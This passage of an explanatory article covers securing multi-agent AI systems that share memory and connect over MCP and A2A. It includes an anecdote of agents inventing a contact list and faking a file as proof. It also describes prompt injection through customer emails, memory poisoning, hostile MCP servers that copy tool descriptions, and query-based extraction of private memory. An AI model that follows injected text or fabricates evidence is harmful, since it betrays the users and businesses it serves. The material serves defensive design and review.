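# Security of multi-agent systems that share memory, exchange asynchronous messages and connect through standard protocols

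## How agents share memory, messages and protocols

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents share a job. One agent might read incoming mail while another keeps records and a third makes payments. In many current systems, agents pass information through a shared memory, messages sent without waiting for a reply, and standard protocols that connect them to tools and other organisations' agents. Securing such a system largely means securing these links, because a false or hostile sentence that enters through a weak agent can travel along any of them to a more powerful one.

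### Agents and their context windows

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and usually some memory. On each turn, ordinary software assembles the model's input, and the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the input and runs the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit.

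*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the stricter definition of an agent in older research, an autonomous entity that perceives an environment and acts on it in pursuit of its objectives, with current practice, where almost any component that uses a language model for a multi-step task counts as an agent. The paper draws on a view of agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the model, rather than fixed code, determines what the program does next. This degree also matters for security. A misleading text can spoil the output of one step even when fixed code chooses the next, but if the model chooses, the text can also change which steps happen.

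A model's context window is the text it reads before producing its next output. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool results, notes from memory and messages from other agents. Developers label these parts, and model makers train their models to give a developer's instruction more weight than a sentence on a web page. But training produces only a tendency, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat a given passage purely as data. Databases had a similar problem when programmers built commands by pasting in users' input. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the input separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

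Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that an agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, such as an email address that accepts mail from anyone, and doesn't need a password or access to the agent's software.

### A shop with four agents

An online shop might run its customer support with four agents, three of which it controls. An intake agent reads customers' emails, so strangers write most of its input. A records agent keeps the shared memory, which holds notes on orders, customers and the shop's rules. A refund agent can refund customers up to $100 through a payments server. The fourth agent belongs to a courier company, and the shop's agents can ask it what happened to a parcel.

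### Shared memory

Shared memory is a persistent store that several agents read and write. It can be a folder of text files, a database or a vector index.

An item enters shared memory when an agent saves it. The intake agent reads an email and produces a note: "Order 5514, customer reports that the lamp arrived with a cracked shade." The records agent saves the note with whatever fields the designers chose, perhaps the order number, the time and the author. The store now holds one model's summary of the email, and that summary may have dropped or altered something.

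Next, software indexes the note so that other agents can find it. In a database, the order number may be enough to look it up. A vector index allows searching by meaning. A separate embedding model converts the note into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions.

To retrieve something, the software converts the question into a vector *q* in the same way and compares it with the vector *d* of each stored note, or of a well-chosen portion of them. A common measure is cosine similarity:

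sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The store returns the few notes with the highest scores. The score measures how similar a note's subject is to the question's, not whether the note is true, who wrote it or whether it still holds. If the shop once accepted complaints within 30 days and now accepts them within 14, the old and new rules will score almost the same against a question about damaged goods, so the store could return either one first.

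Finally, the software pastes the notes into the reading agent's context window alongside other text. Unless it also includes each note's author and date, the model cannot reliably tell a rule that the shop's manager wrote from a sentence that the intake agent copied out of a stranger's email.

### Messages without waiting

An agent can call another agent and wait for the answer. Waiting is wasteful when the answer takes an hour, so many systems use asynchronous messages, which let the sender continue with other work after sending. The message often goes into a queue, a program that holds messages until the receiver takes them. The receiver typically confirms each message after processing it, and the queue makes an unconfirmed message available again after a set time.

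The sender can get the result by polling, which means checking at intervals whether the work has finished, or by leaving a callback, an address to which the receiver delivers the result. A callback address on the web is called a webhook. The agent run that sent the request may have ended by the time the result arrives. The software then starts a new run and rebuilds the context window from saved history, so the model may process the result with quite different text in its context than when it made the request.

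Suppose the refund agent sends a request and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, or the receiver may have crashed before doing the work or just after finishing it. The receiver may also still be working, or its reply may have been lost. The sender can't tell these cases apart, and waiting longer doesn't settle the matter because the reply could still arrive just after the sender gives up. Any timeout is therefore a guess, and it tends to be a worse guess for agents than for ordinary programs because one run of an agent can take seconds and the next an hour. If the request was to pay back $80, the sender could pay the customer twice by resending a request that went through, or leave the customer unpaid by not resending one that failed. Such systems therefore need safeguards against lost and repeated messages.

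### One tool call over MCP

Queues and memory stores usually sit inside one organisation. Agents increasingly use two open standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), to reach systems that other people built. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* explains that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how it delegates work to another agent.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents. The application that runs the agent is the host, and inside it sits a client, the component that exchanges messages with the server. The shop's payments server offers two tools, `create_refund` and `submit_refund`. Under the current rules, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, a call to the first of them goes like this:

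1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The reply also states how long the client may reuse the list (five minutes, in the specification's example).
2. The host's software puts the names and descriptions into the model's context window. The model produces a choice of tool and the arguments: `create_refund`, order 5514, $80. The model itself contacts nobody.
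3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with that name and those arguments.
4. The server checks the arguments, does the work and returns a result, which can hold text, structured data or both. If it needs something further, such as a confirmation from the user, it returns a result of the type `input_required`, and the client repeats the call under a new request number with the answer attached.
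5. The client adds the result to the context window, and the model produces its next step.

Text from the server's operator reaches the model as tool descriptions, tool results and error messages. A malformed request produces a protocol error, which the client may or may not pass on to the model, but a failure inside the tool, such as one caused by an invalid date, comes back as an ordinary result with an error flag. The specification recommends showing these tool failures to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

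In the previous version of the Model Context Protocol, 2025-11-25, a client connecting over the web started with a handshake, according to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request in a header that the model never saw. Version 2026-07-28 removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it. The draft specification also forbids servers to treat an open connection as a conversation.

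Much work still needs to carry over from one call to the next, so the server now returns an explicit handle. In the shop, `create_refund` returns an identifier, such as `rf_20c9`, which the model must include as an argument when it calls `submit_refund`. Handles have no special status in the protocol and are passed as ordinary strings in results and arguments.

An identifier that used to travel in a hidden header is now a handle in the model's context window, beside customers' emails. The project's maintainers regard this as an improvement because the model can see the handle, combine it with others and pass it between steps. This is probably more convenient, but it is also less secure, because the model can copy the wrong handle or write one into shared memory. The server therefore has to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

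### One delegated task over A2A

A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other. The shop sees a description of the courier agent, the state of the task it has handed over, and whatever the agent returns, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan.

An Agent Card describes an agent's abilities, addresses and login requirements. The refund agent's software fetches the courier's card from a fixed path on the courier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, though a private registry or a configuration file can also supply it. According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, the optional features it supports and its skills, each with a description and perhaps some example requests. The software uses the first address it can. The skill descriptions may well go into the refund agent's context window,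 which would make the card another source of outside text there.

The client logs in using a method listed in the card, then calls `SendMessage`. A message has an identifier, a role that shows which side sent it, and one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. In its message, the shop uses a text part to ask whether the parcel was damaged in transit and a data part to give the tracking number.

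The courier's agent can reply to a simple question with a message. The shop's question requires a search of depot records, so the agent creates a task, with an identifier generated by the courier's server and a context identifier that links related tasks. The task starts as `SUBMITTED` and moves to `WORKING`. It could pause at `INPUT_REQUIRED` if the courier wanted a photograph of the box, or at `AUTH_REQUIRED` if it needed further authorisation. The shop could then supply either in a new message with the same task identifier. A task ends as `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED`. After that it accepts no more messages, and a follow-up question needs a new task under the same context identifier.

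Meanwhile the shop can poll with `GetTask`, receive streamed updates over an open connection, or register a webhook. The specification is inconsistent about when `SendMessage` returns its first reply. One passage requires it to return immediately, while another makes it wait until the task ends or pauses unless the client sets `returnImmediately`. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, recommends setting that option for anything slower than a page load.

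When the task reaches `COMPLETED`, its output arrives as an artifact, the protocol's term for a result such as a document or a block of data. Here the artifact is a short report that a depot scan recorded a crushed corner on the box. The shop can read the report but cannot see the records behind it, and it cannot tell from the protocol whether the courier's agent looked at the right parcel.

The division between tools and agents is looser in practice than these two walk-throughs suggest. Predoaia and colleagues built the same small team of agents once on MCP and once on A2A, with one agent to coordinate, one to generate a software model and two to check it. MCP was lighter, but the developers had to write their own conversation and task tracking. A2A had both built in but was considerably more complex to implement. The researchers present this as experience from one narrow workflow. Their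 work shows that an agent can sit behind an MCP server, so something listed as a tool may have its own context window and may be open to prompt injection. MCP also has an optional extension for slow work, Tasks, under which a server answers a tool call with a task handle that the client then polls.

### Versions, governance and adoption

The current version of MCP is 2026-07-28, named for its release date. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), this version removes sessions, moves Tasks out of the core protocol and makes several smaller changes, such as ending automatic redelivery when a response stream breaks. Deprecated features now stay in the specification for at least twelve months, but the handshake and sessions were removed immediately. Anyone reviewing an MCP system should therefore check early which version each server uses, because the version determines where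 state is kept.

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The project froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and on August 17 it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that also houses MCP. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version as of November and 1.1 as a release candidate. Version 1.0 changed the message format and broke software written for 0.3, and Ghumare warns that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, now lists the wrong fields. Agents still have to treat a request with no version header as 0.3.

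Judging by public figures, MCP is the more widely used protocol. On the day of the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so downloads are better evidence of growth than of the number of working systems. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 MCP servers.

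A2A's adoption is usually measured by counting the organisations that support it. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 in April. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) repeated that number in August and added that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built support into their cloud platforms. Actual use remains rather uncertain, because an organisation can support a standard without sending much traffic over it.

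### An $80 refund

A customer emails the shop to say that a lamp, order 5514, arrived with a cracked shade, and asks for the $80 back. The intake agent reads the email and writes a note about the cracked shade, which the records agent saves, and a refund request, which goes into the refund agent's queue.

The refund agent takes the request a minute later. Its software looks up order 5514 in shared memory and pastes three items into the context window: a payment of $80, a delivery date from last week and the note about the shade. The order has no earlier refund. The agent then sends its question to the courier's agent and registers a webhook, and the run ends. Six minutes later the damage report arrives, and the software starts a new run with the saved history and the report in the context window.

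The report matches the complaint, and $80 is within the $100 limit. The model calls `create_refund`, receives `rf_20c9`, and passes it to `submit_refund`. The payments server returns a confirmation. The refund agent sends the outcome to the other two agents. The records agent saves it so that the agents will find it if they receive a second request for the same lamp, and the intake agent writes to tell the customer that the money is on its way.

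Everything worked, but the refund agent never read the customer's email. It read the intake agent's account of the email, once in the queue message and again in the shared-memory note. The note could easily look like a second report that confirmed the first.

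## Mapping the trust boundaries

The refund agent paid $80 because of an email it never read, and the agent's own settings would not reveal this. Finding such dependencies requires a map of the system's trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts that should not fully trust each other.

### Drawing the map

The map starts as four lists:

1. every source of outside text, such as emails, web pages, tool descriptions and tool results
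2. every store, including saved run histories and shared documents as well as the main memory
3. every channel, such as queues, webhooks and direct calls
4. every action with effects outside the system, such as a payment or a sent email

For each item, the reviewer records who can write to it (or trigger it, if it is an action) and who acts on it. The reviewer then works backwards. If the intake agent writes to a queue, the reviewer asks whose words the agent might be passing on, and keeps asking until the trail reaches an outsider or ends inside the company.

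Shared stores are easy to overlook as links between agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count anything through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can edit. Few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents across business functions, but employees' separate assistants could still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code. A list of agents and their official connections would probably miss these links.

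For the shop, the map looks like this:

| Item | Who writes to it or triggers it | Outsiders whose words can reach it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails (source) | Anyone | Anyone | Intake agent |
| Payment tool descriptions and results (source) | Payments server's operator | Payments server's operator | Refund agent |
| Courier's Agent Card and reports (source) | Courier | Courier | Refund agent |
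| Order and customer notes (store) | Records agent | Anyone | Intake and refund agents |
| Shop rules (store) | Manager and records agent | Anyone, through the records agent | All three shop agents |
| Refund agent's saved history (store) | Refund agent's software | Anyone | Refund agent, on its next run |
| Messages to the records agent (channel) | Intake and refund agents | Anyone | Records agent |
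| Refund queue (channel) | Intake agent | Anyone | Refund agent |
| Webhook for courier results (channel) | Courier, or anyone with the address if the shop doesn't check the sender | The same | Refund agent |
| Question to the courier (action) | Refund agent | Anyone | Courier's agent |
| Refund of up to $100 (action) | Refund agent | Anyone | Payments server |
| Reply to a customer (action) | Intake agent | Anyone | Customer |

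The important entry is "Anyone" in the refund row. A customer's words can reach the refund agent through both the queue and the shared memory, as they did with the $80 lamp. This makes the refund agent a potential confused deputy, a program that someone can get to do things they don't have permission to do themselves. Someone who reviewed the shop's three agents one at a time could still reasonably approve them all, because none of them can both read strangers' emails and make payments.

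The $100 limit applies to each refund, so a customer with ten orders could try to get $1,000. The courier's damage report is an independent check only if the refund agent gets the tracking number from a source the customer can't control, such as the order database. If the number comes from the intake agent's note, a dishonest customer could supply the number of another parcel that really was crushed, and an accurate report would then support a false claim. A field should have its own row when a payment depends on it alone.

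### Accidents, model errors and attacks

Suppose the shop refunds a lamp 20 days after delivery, although it now accepts complaints only within 14 days. This could be an accident, if the old 30-day rule was still in memory and the search returned it. It could be a model error, if the intake agent misread a date and noted that the lamp had arrived last week. Or it could be an attack called memory poisoning, if a customer's email contained a sentence extending the deadline and the records agent saved it among the shop's rules.

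Each cause needs a different control. The shop could have prevented the accident by removing the old rule when the new one took effect, the misreading by taking delivery dates from the courier's data, and the attack by letting only the manager write rules. Each measure would have prevented only one of the three refunds.

A second model that catches 95 of 100 random misreadings may protect much less against an attacker who can keep rewriting an email until it gets through.

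Honest errors can still do a lot of damage. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

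*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) divides threat sources into malicious people, compromised agents, and accidental causes such as configuration errors and mismatched versions. A model that is working normally but misreads an email doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, so a reviewer who uses this scheme should add a fourth group for such errors.

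### What an attacker can touch

Labels such as "insider" don't identify which rows of the map are at risk. It is more useful to describe an attacker by what they can touch:

- *Content.* The attacker can place text where an agent will read it, which in the shop takes only an email. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. This is a count of attempts, so it gives no success rate.
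- *One memory entry.* The attacker can create or change a saved item, which then affects every agent that retrieves it. A separate flaw in Moltbook let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after someone had checked it.
- *One agent.* The attacker controls an agent's output and can use all its permissions. How bad this is depends on the agent. The intake agent could request refunds on any order, while the records agent could rewrite the rules that the others follow.
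- *One server.* The attacker chooses the tool descriptions and results that a connected agent receives.
- *The message channel.* The attacker can read, forge, alter, delay or repeat messages without controlling the agent at either end. In the shop, this could mean sending a false damage report to the webhook.

A threat model should also state what the attacker can't do, because no design is secure against an attacker who can do everything. For example, in an experiment on the server position, Anbiaee and colleagues assume an attacker who can run an MCP server that the client finds alongside legitimate ones, but can't break into machines, defeat encryption or intercept network traffic.

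They connected a payments client to two servers, one legitimate and one hostile, that offered a tool with the same name, and ran the same task 100 times under each condition. A client that took the first matching tool on its list called the hostile server in all 100 runs when that server came first and in none when it came second. A client that scored the tools' descriptions against the task chose the hostile server every time when only that server's description contained reassuring wording. When the attacker copied the legitimate description and the client broke ties at random, the hostile server received 52 of the 100 calls.

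The experiment shows that a tool's name and description are not enough to identify its provider, so the map should record which server each tool must come from. It can't show how often real clients call the wrong server, because the results of 0 and 100 follow directly from the selection rules and 52 is about what a coin toss would produce.

### Rating the protocols

Anbiaee and colleagues also compared MCP and A2A with two less common protocols. Under Agora, agents negotiate how to communicate by exchanging documents that define a message format. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives agents cryptographic identifiers that don't depend on one central authority.

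Following guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, the researchers listed twelve weaknesses, four each for setting up a system, operating it and updating it. For every protocol, they rated each weakness from 1 to 3 for likelihood (*L*) and for impact (*I*), then multiplied the two:

*R* = *L* × *I*

They counted a risk (*R*) of 1 or 2 as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. A frequent but minor problem and a rare but severe one both score 3, so the final rating can hide a difference that matters a great deal to whoever is responsible for the system.

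MCP and Agora were the riskiest overall. MCP's main problem was that it didn't require signatures tying tools and updates to their providers. In Agora, agents state their own identities, and someone can alter the documents they exchange. A2A ranked in the middle because its login tokens tend to limit the damage from one compromised agent, but it doesn't force those tokens to expire quickly. ANP generally did best because of its identifiers, but no protocol was low-risk throughout.

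The researchers based these ratings on expert judgement of the specifications because the protocols had few public deployments to study. The ratings therefore don't measure how often attacks happen. Some details also need checking against current versions, since the analysis predates the July 2026 release of MCP and counts unsigned Agent Cards against A2A, although A2A's specification lets operators sign them.

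The shop needs both MCP and A2A, so the ranking wouldn't help it choose between them. The twelve weaknesses are more useful because the shop can check each connection for them. For example, it could check whether old credentials still work after an update, or whether someone could reinstall a version with a known flaw.

### When the other agent belongs to someone else

The shop can change its own queue, but it can't inspect the courier's logs. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for Australia's industry department in August 2026, sort deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. The risks accumulate from one tier to the next:

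| Tier | What binds the agents | Some risks that become important | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | Misread handoffs; shared blind spots among agents using the same model; records split between agents | The three shop agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Different meanings for the same term; conflicting interests; logs that the other side can't see; actions that one side can't undo | The courier's agent, under a contract |
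| Open environment | At most, voluntary standards | Unknown counterparties; fake identities; no authority that can remove a bad agent | An agent writing on a customer's behalf |

At the first tier, the organisation can apply every control itself. At the second, some controls need an agreement or shared infrastructure. At the third, many depend on public systems that are still immature.

The same fault can therefore do more harm at a higher tier. In one of the framework's invented examples, a buyer cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the buyer's and seller's agents belonged to one company, a manager could probably cancel the order. Here the seller may already have acted on the order, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

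A system's tier can also change without the company deciding to change it. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers gains an agent the company doesn't govern as soon as a customer uses one. The shop's inbox accepts mail from anyone, so the shop should plan for the open tier there even if all its other agents are its own. The framework's more cautious option for such cases is to give the exposed agent a narrow job and few possible actions. This seems right for the intake agent, which only has to sort and answer complaints.

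### How likely the problems are

A map of trust boundaries shows what could happen but not how often, and developers' bug reports provide some evidence of frequency. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects and narrowed them to 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. Problems with coordinating and running agents were the most common, at 22.0%, followed by memory and state problems, at 14.7%. Communication problems made up 2.6%, and security problems 0.3% (three issues).

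Most of the memory problems were mundane. Agents lost context in 42 cases and had inconsistent views of shared state in 36. One developer reported that a second agent often couldn't see what the first had stored. Another found that some updates from agents running in parallel were missing from the final result. The three security issues were potentially much more serious. In one, software unpacked incoming agent data in a way that let attackers run commands remotely. In another, wrong user IDs caused agents to return other people's data.

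Security problems may be more common than the study suggests, because developers often report vulnerabilities privately and nobody files an issue about an attack that went unnoticed. In a random test sample of 500 issues, human reviewers judged 102 relevant. That rate would imply about 4,700 relevant issues in the whole collection, but the final selection contains only 944, so it was either much stricter or missed a lot. It also includes feature requests, which made up 13.2%. The study is good evidence that developers regularly struggle with shared state, but its 14.7% figure isn't the probability that a given system's memory will fail.

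Expert lists have the opposite bias, because their compilers look for security risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released a top ten for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the three entries closest to the shop's problems. Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) covers corrupted memory that affects an agent's later behaviour. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) covers unprotected messages that let an attacker impersonate an agent or inject instructions. Cascading failures (ASI08) covers errors in one agent that spread through connected workflows.

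A reviewer can check for the first two categories in the store and channel rows. The third is useful because a cascade passes through several rows, so checking each row separately can miss it.

None of this establishes how likely the risks are. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the announcement of the list, describes all ten risks as ones early adopters have experienced. Of these three, however, it names an incident only for memory poisoning, an attack on Gemini's memory, and it gives no frequencies. Hundreds of people contributed to the list, so inclusion is decent evidence that specialists take a risk seriously. Estimating a probability would also require knowing how many systems were exposed and how many attacks failed.

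Without such figures, the shop can rank the paths by how easily an attacker can enter them and how much harm could result. The path from email to refund should come first, because anyone can send an email and the shop may not get the money back.

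## Controlling who can read and write shared memory

The shop has to decide which notes in its shared memory an agent may see while working on a given case, and which it may change.

### Why similarity search is not access control

A vector index ranks notes only by subject, regardless of who is asking, so a customer's question about a cracked lamp also retrieves notes about other customers' cracked lamps. Telling the model not to reveal other customers' details is a weak fix because those details are already in its context window.

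*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how much private data an attacker can extract from an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. The researchers tested their attack, MEXTRA, on two agents built on GPT-4o, one for health records and one for online shopping, each with 200 past user queries in memory. Thirty attack queries extracted 50 private records from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Each query could expose only the records the agent retrieved for it, at most four for the health agent and three for the shopping agent, so the attack varied its queries to reach different records. More records leaked when the agents retrieved more per query and, generally, when their memories were larger.

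The health agent originally matched texts by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers switched it to cosine similarity, the same attack still extracted 20 to 27 records, depending on the embedding model, though this was far fewer than with edit distance. Both agents pooled all users' records without any separation, so the experiment did not test how well access control works. It also covered only single agents. *Topology Matters*, by Liu, Cao and colleagues, studied extraction by one agent from another and found that leakage depends on how the agents are connected.

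### Separate stores, scopes and checked reads

The simplest protection is to give each customer or agent a separate memory store, so that searching one store can't return another's records. But the shop would have to copy its rules into every store and keep the copies up to date.

Alternatively, one store can hold everything, with a scope attached to each item. Microsoft's AIM, which Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe, uses two scopes. User *u* may see memory *m* under this rule:

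*V*(*u*, *m*) = (*m* is public) or (*m* is private and *u* owns it)

The index applies the rule before ranking, so another user's private memories are never candidates. Filtering after ranking would be worse, even if the filter never missed an item, because the five best matches might all belong to other users and the agent would then get nothing.

A third option is to put a service between the agents and the store that checks each item before releasing it. This allows more complicated rules and provides one place to log reads, but it only works if no agent can access the store directly.

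*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users. In these experiments, splitting the memory store, filtering by owner and checking ownership of the returned text could each block disclosure between users. A cautious designer can combine all three methods.

AIM's weak point is that it relies on a language model to label each memory public or private. On 672 simulated interactions, the best of five models averaged 96.0% correct labels and the worst 89.5%. The index enforces wrong labels too, so everyone can read a private note that the model marked public. The shop could avoid most of these errors by having ordinary software set each memory's scope based on its source. Anything from a customer's email would then stay with that customer's case unless the manager released it.

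### The access condition

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, state the requirement formally. In slightly simplified notation:

*w* ∈ *r* ⇒ auth(*a*, *s*, *G*)

Here *r* is the result that agent *a* receives, *w* is any item in it, *s* is that item's scope, and *G* is the set of access rules. The function auth is true if the rules let the agent see items with that scope. In words, a result may contain an item only if the agent is entitled to the item's scope. The scopes are nested, so an item can belong to one agent, to a group of agents (a "fleet") or to a whole tenant (one customer organisation of the memory service). The paper's design also has a restricted scope for items with their own policy.

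A store that never returns anything satisfies the condition, so a test also has to count the permitted items that the store fails to return.

The shop should treat the refund agent and its current case together as the caller. The agent works on a different customer's case every few minutes, and its credentials may well entitle it to all order notes. If the agent alone were the caller, the condition would hold even when it read one customer's notes while handling another's refund. The shop's software should supply the case identifier, because a prompt injection could make the model supply a different one.

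### Every route to an item

The condition has to hold on every route by which an item can reach a caller, and developers have missed several of them.

A product can have more than one search function, and each needs to filter results by access rights. According to *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), a product called AgentMemory failed tests of isolation between users, and a later bug report found that its shared search function left out the filter for agent scope.

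Fetching an item by its identifier often uses different code from search. Identifiers are hard to keep secret because agents copy them into messages and logs. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes a review interface where a request to approve or reject a memory succeeds only if the memory's identifier, agent and current status all match. Every refusal returns the same message, so a caller can't tell which check failed. All reviewers still share one login credential, so the interface doesn't separate them from each other.

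Leaks through summaries are easier to miss, because the restricted item itself never leaves the store. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a system that extracted facts from agents' notes. One agent, Alice, wrote in a private note that she was meeting someone at 3 pm. The code that saved the extracted fact didn't record an owner, and the system treated items without an owner as shared, so every agent could read the fact. The developers caught the flaw before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line that copied the owner from the note to the fact.

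Copying one owner isn't enough for a summary of several notes. Only callers who may read all the sources should be able to read the summary:

readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(source *n*)

This is an instance of what *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls scope non-expansion. It can be very restrictive. For example, only the manager might be able to read a summary of a hundred customers' complaints, and the manager would have to release a version without personal details, such as a count of cracked lamps, for anyone else to use.

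Duplicate checks can also leak information. If the store returns "already saved" when an agent submits a guess about another customer, the agent learns that the guess was right. AIM therefore compares a new private memory only with the same user's private memories.

Finally, an agent can pass on data it is allowed to read. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) tested an attack that works through an external tool and uses the agent's memory to persist across sessions. The attack extracted up to 80.0% of records when users could trigger it without limit, and 47.0% with only 20 triggers. Isolation mechanisms didn't prevent this. The shop should therefore treat anything an agent sends to a tool as readable by the tool's operator.

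### MemClaw and ArgusFleet

Margalit and colleagues tested how far MemClaw, a commercial multi-tenant memory service, met the access condition. They wrote an open-source program, ArgusFleet, to test it and ran the main tests inside a single tenant on May 30, 2026.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Searches that should not have returned an item but did | 72 of 164 |
| Searches that should have returned an item but did not | 4 of 28 |
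| Forbidden fetches by identifier that succeeded after the fix | 0 of 36 |
| Four-step provenance chains rebuilt in full | 50 of 50 |
| New facts that agents in the same group could find | 117 of 120 |
| New facts that agents in other groups could find | 0 of 80 |
| Writes that the duplicate filter rejected in the contradiction test | 206 of 400 |
| Contradictions resolved when the store admitted both writes | 90 of 90 |

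The search test used four groups of six agents. One agent in each group saved two secrets, one for the group and one for itself, and then all 24 agents searched for all eight secrets. Of the 192 searches, 164 should have returned nothing, but 72 of those (43.9%) returned the secret.

The searches that produced the 43.9% leak used a credential for the whole tenant and named the searching agent's group in a filter. They show that the filter was unreliable, but not what an agent with a narrower credential would have received. In the separate test of new facts, searches from other groups found nothing in 80 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with that leak. The two tests used different texts and numbers of items, and the paper doesn't establish which result is more typical.

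The fetch test gave a clearer result. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level, and only agents at level 2 or above may read other groups' items. The researchers gave an agent a level 1 credential, and it fetched another group's item by identifier. The service correctly identified the agent, but the code for fetching checked only the tenant. The operator fixed this the next day. In a re-test, level 1 agents got none of 36 forbidden items, while level 2 agents got all 36 permitted ones. A refused caller now gets a "not found" reply, which doesn't reveal whether the item exists. The re-test covered only fetches, so it doesn't change the search result.

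MemClaw filters out near-duplicates before it checks for contradictions, so it can reject a new statement that closely resembles the one it contradicts. When one agent saves "the service runs in region A" and another saves "the service runs in region B", MemClaw should mark the older statement as outdated. It did so whenever it admitted both, but the filter rejected just over half of the writes. Some of these rejections came from repetitive test data, and the researchers couldn't separate the two causes. In the shop, a filter like this could reject the new 14-day rule as a copy of the 30-day rule and leave the old one in force.

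Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw, and the same group built both the service and the test. They measured only MemClaw, without a baseline, so the results can't be used to tell whether it is better or worse than its competitors. They also didn't test isolation between tenants. But they published results that make their own product look bad, along with the event logs, so the study is quite good evidence that a service can have a correct access rule and still fail to apply it.

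### Permissions that change

MemClaw stores a scope with each item. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, instead work out access at each read from the permissions in force at that moment. One table lists the agents that each user may call, and another lists the resources, such as databases and tools, that each agent may use. Each item *m* carries a permanent record of the agents that helped create it, A(*m*), and the resources they used, R(*m*). When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, it may read these items:

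M(*u*, *a*, *t*) = { *m* : A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*) and R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*) }

A(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents that user *u* may call at time *t*, and R(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources that agent *a* may use at that time. Suppose the refund agent saves a note based on the courier's data. The intake agent can't read the note while it has no access to that data. If the shop grants or later withdraws access, the note becomes readable or unreadable to the intake agent without anyone relabeling it.

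But the formula alone wouldn't protect the shop's customers from each other. They all write to the same intake agent, so a note made from one customer's email would pass the test for every other customer. The framework handles this by giving each user a private tier and using a write policy to decide which tier an item belongs in, which brings back the labelling problem from AIM.

Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the framework with simulated users, granting permissions step by step and then withdrawing them. The agents used only the resources that the current permissions allowed, and accuracy rose and fell with access. The researchers describe adherence to the rules as provable in the abstract, but acknowledge in the limitations section that the language models may occasionally breach them. Collaborative Memory has the better design for changing permissions, but the MemClaw study has better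 evidence about what goes wrong in a running service.

### Who may write

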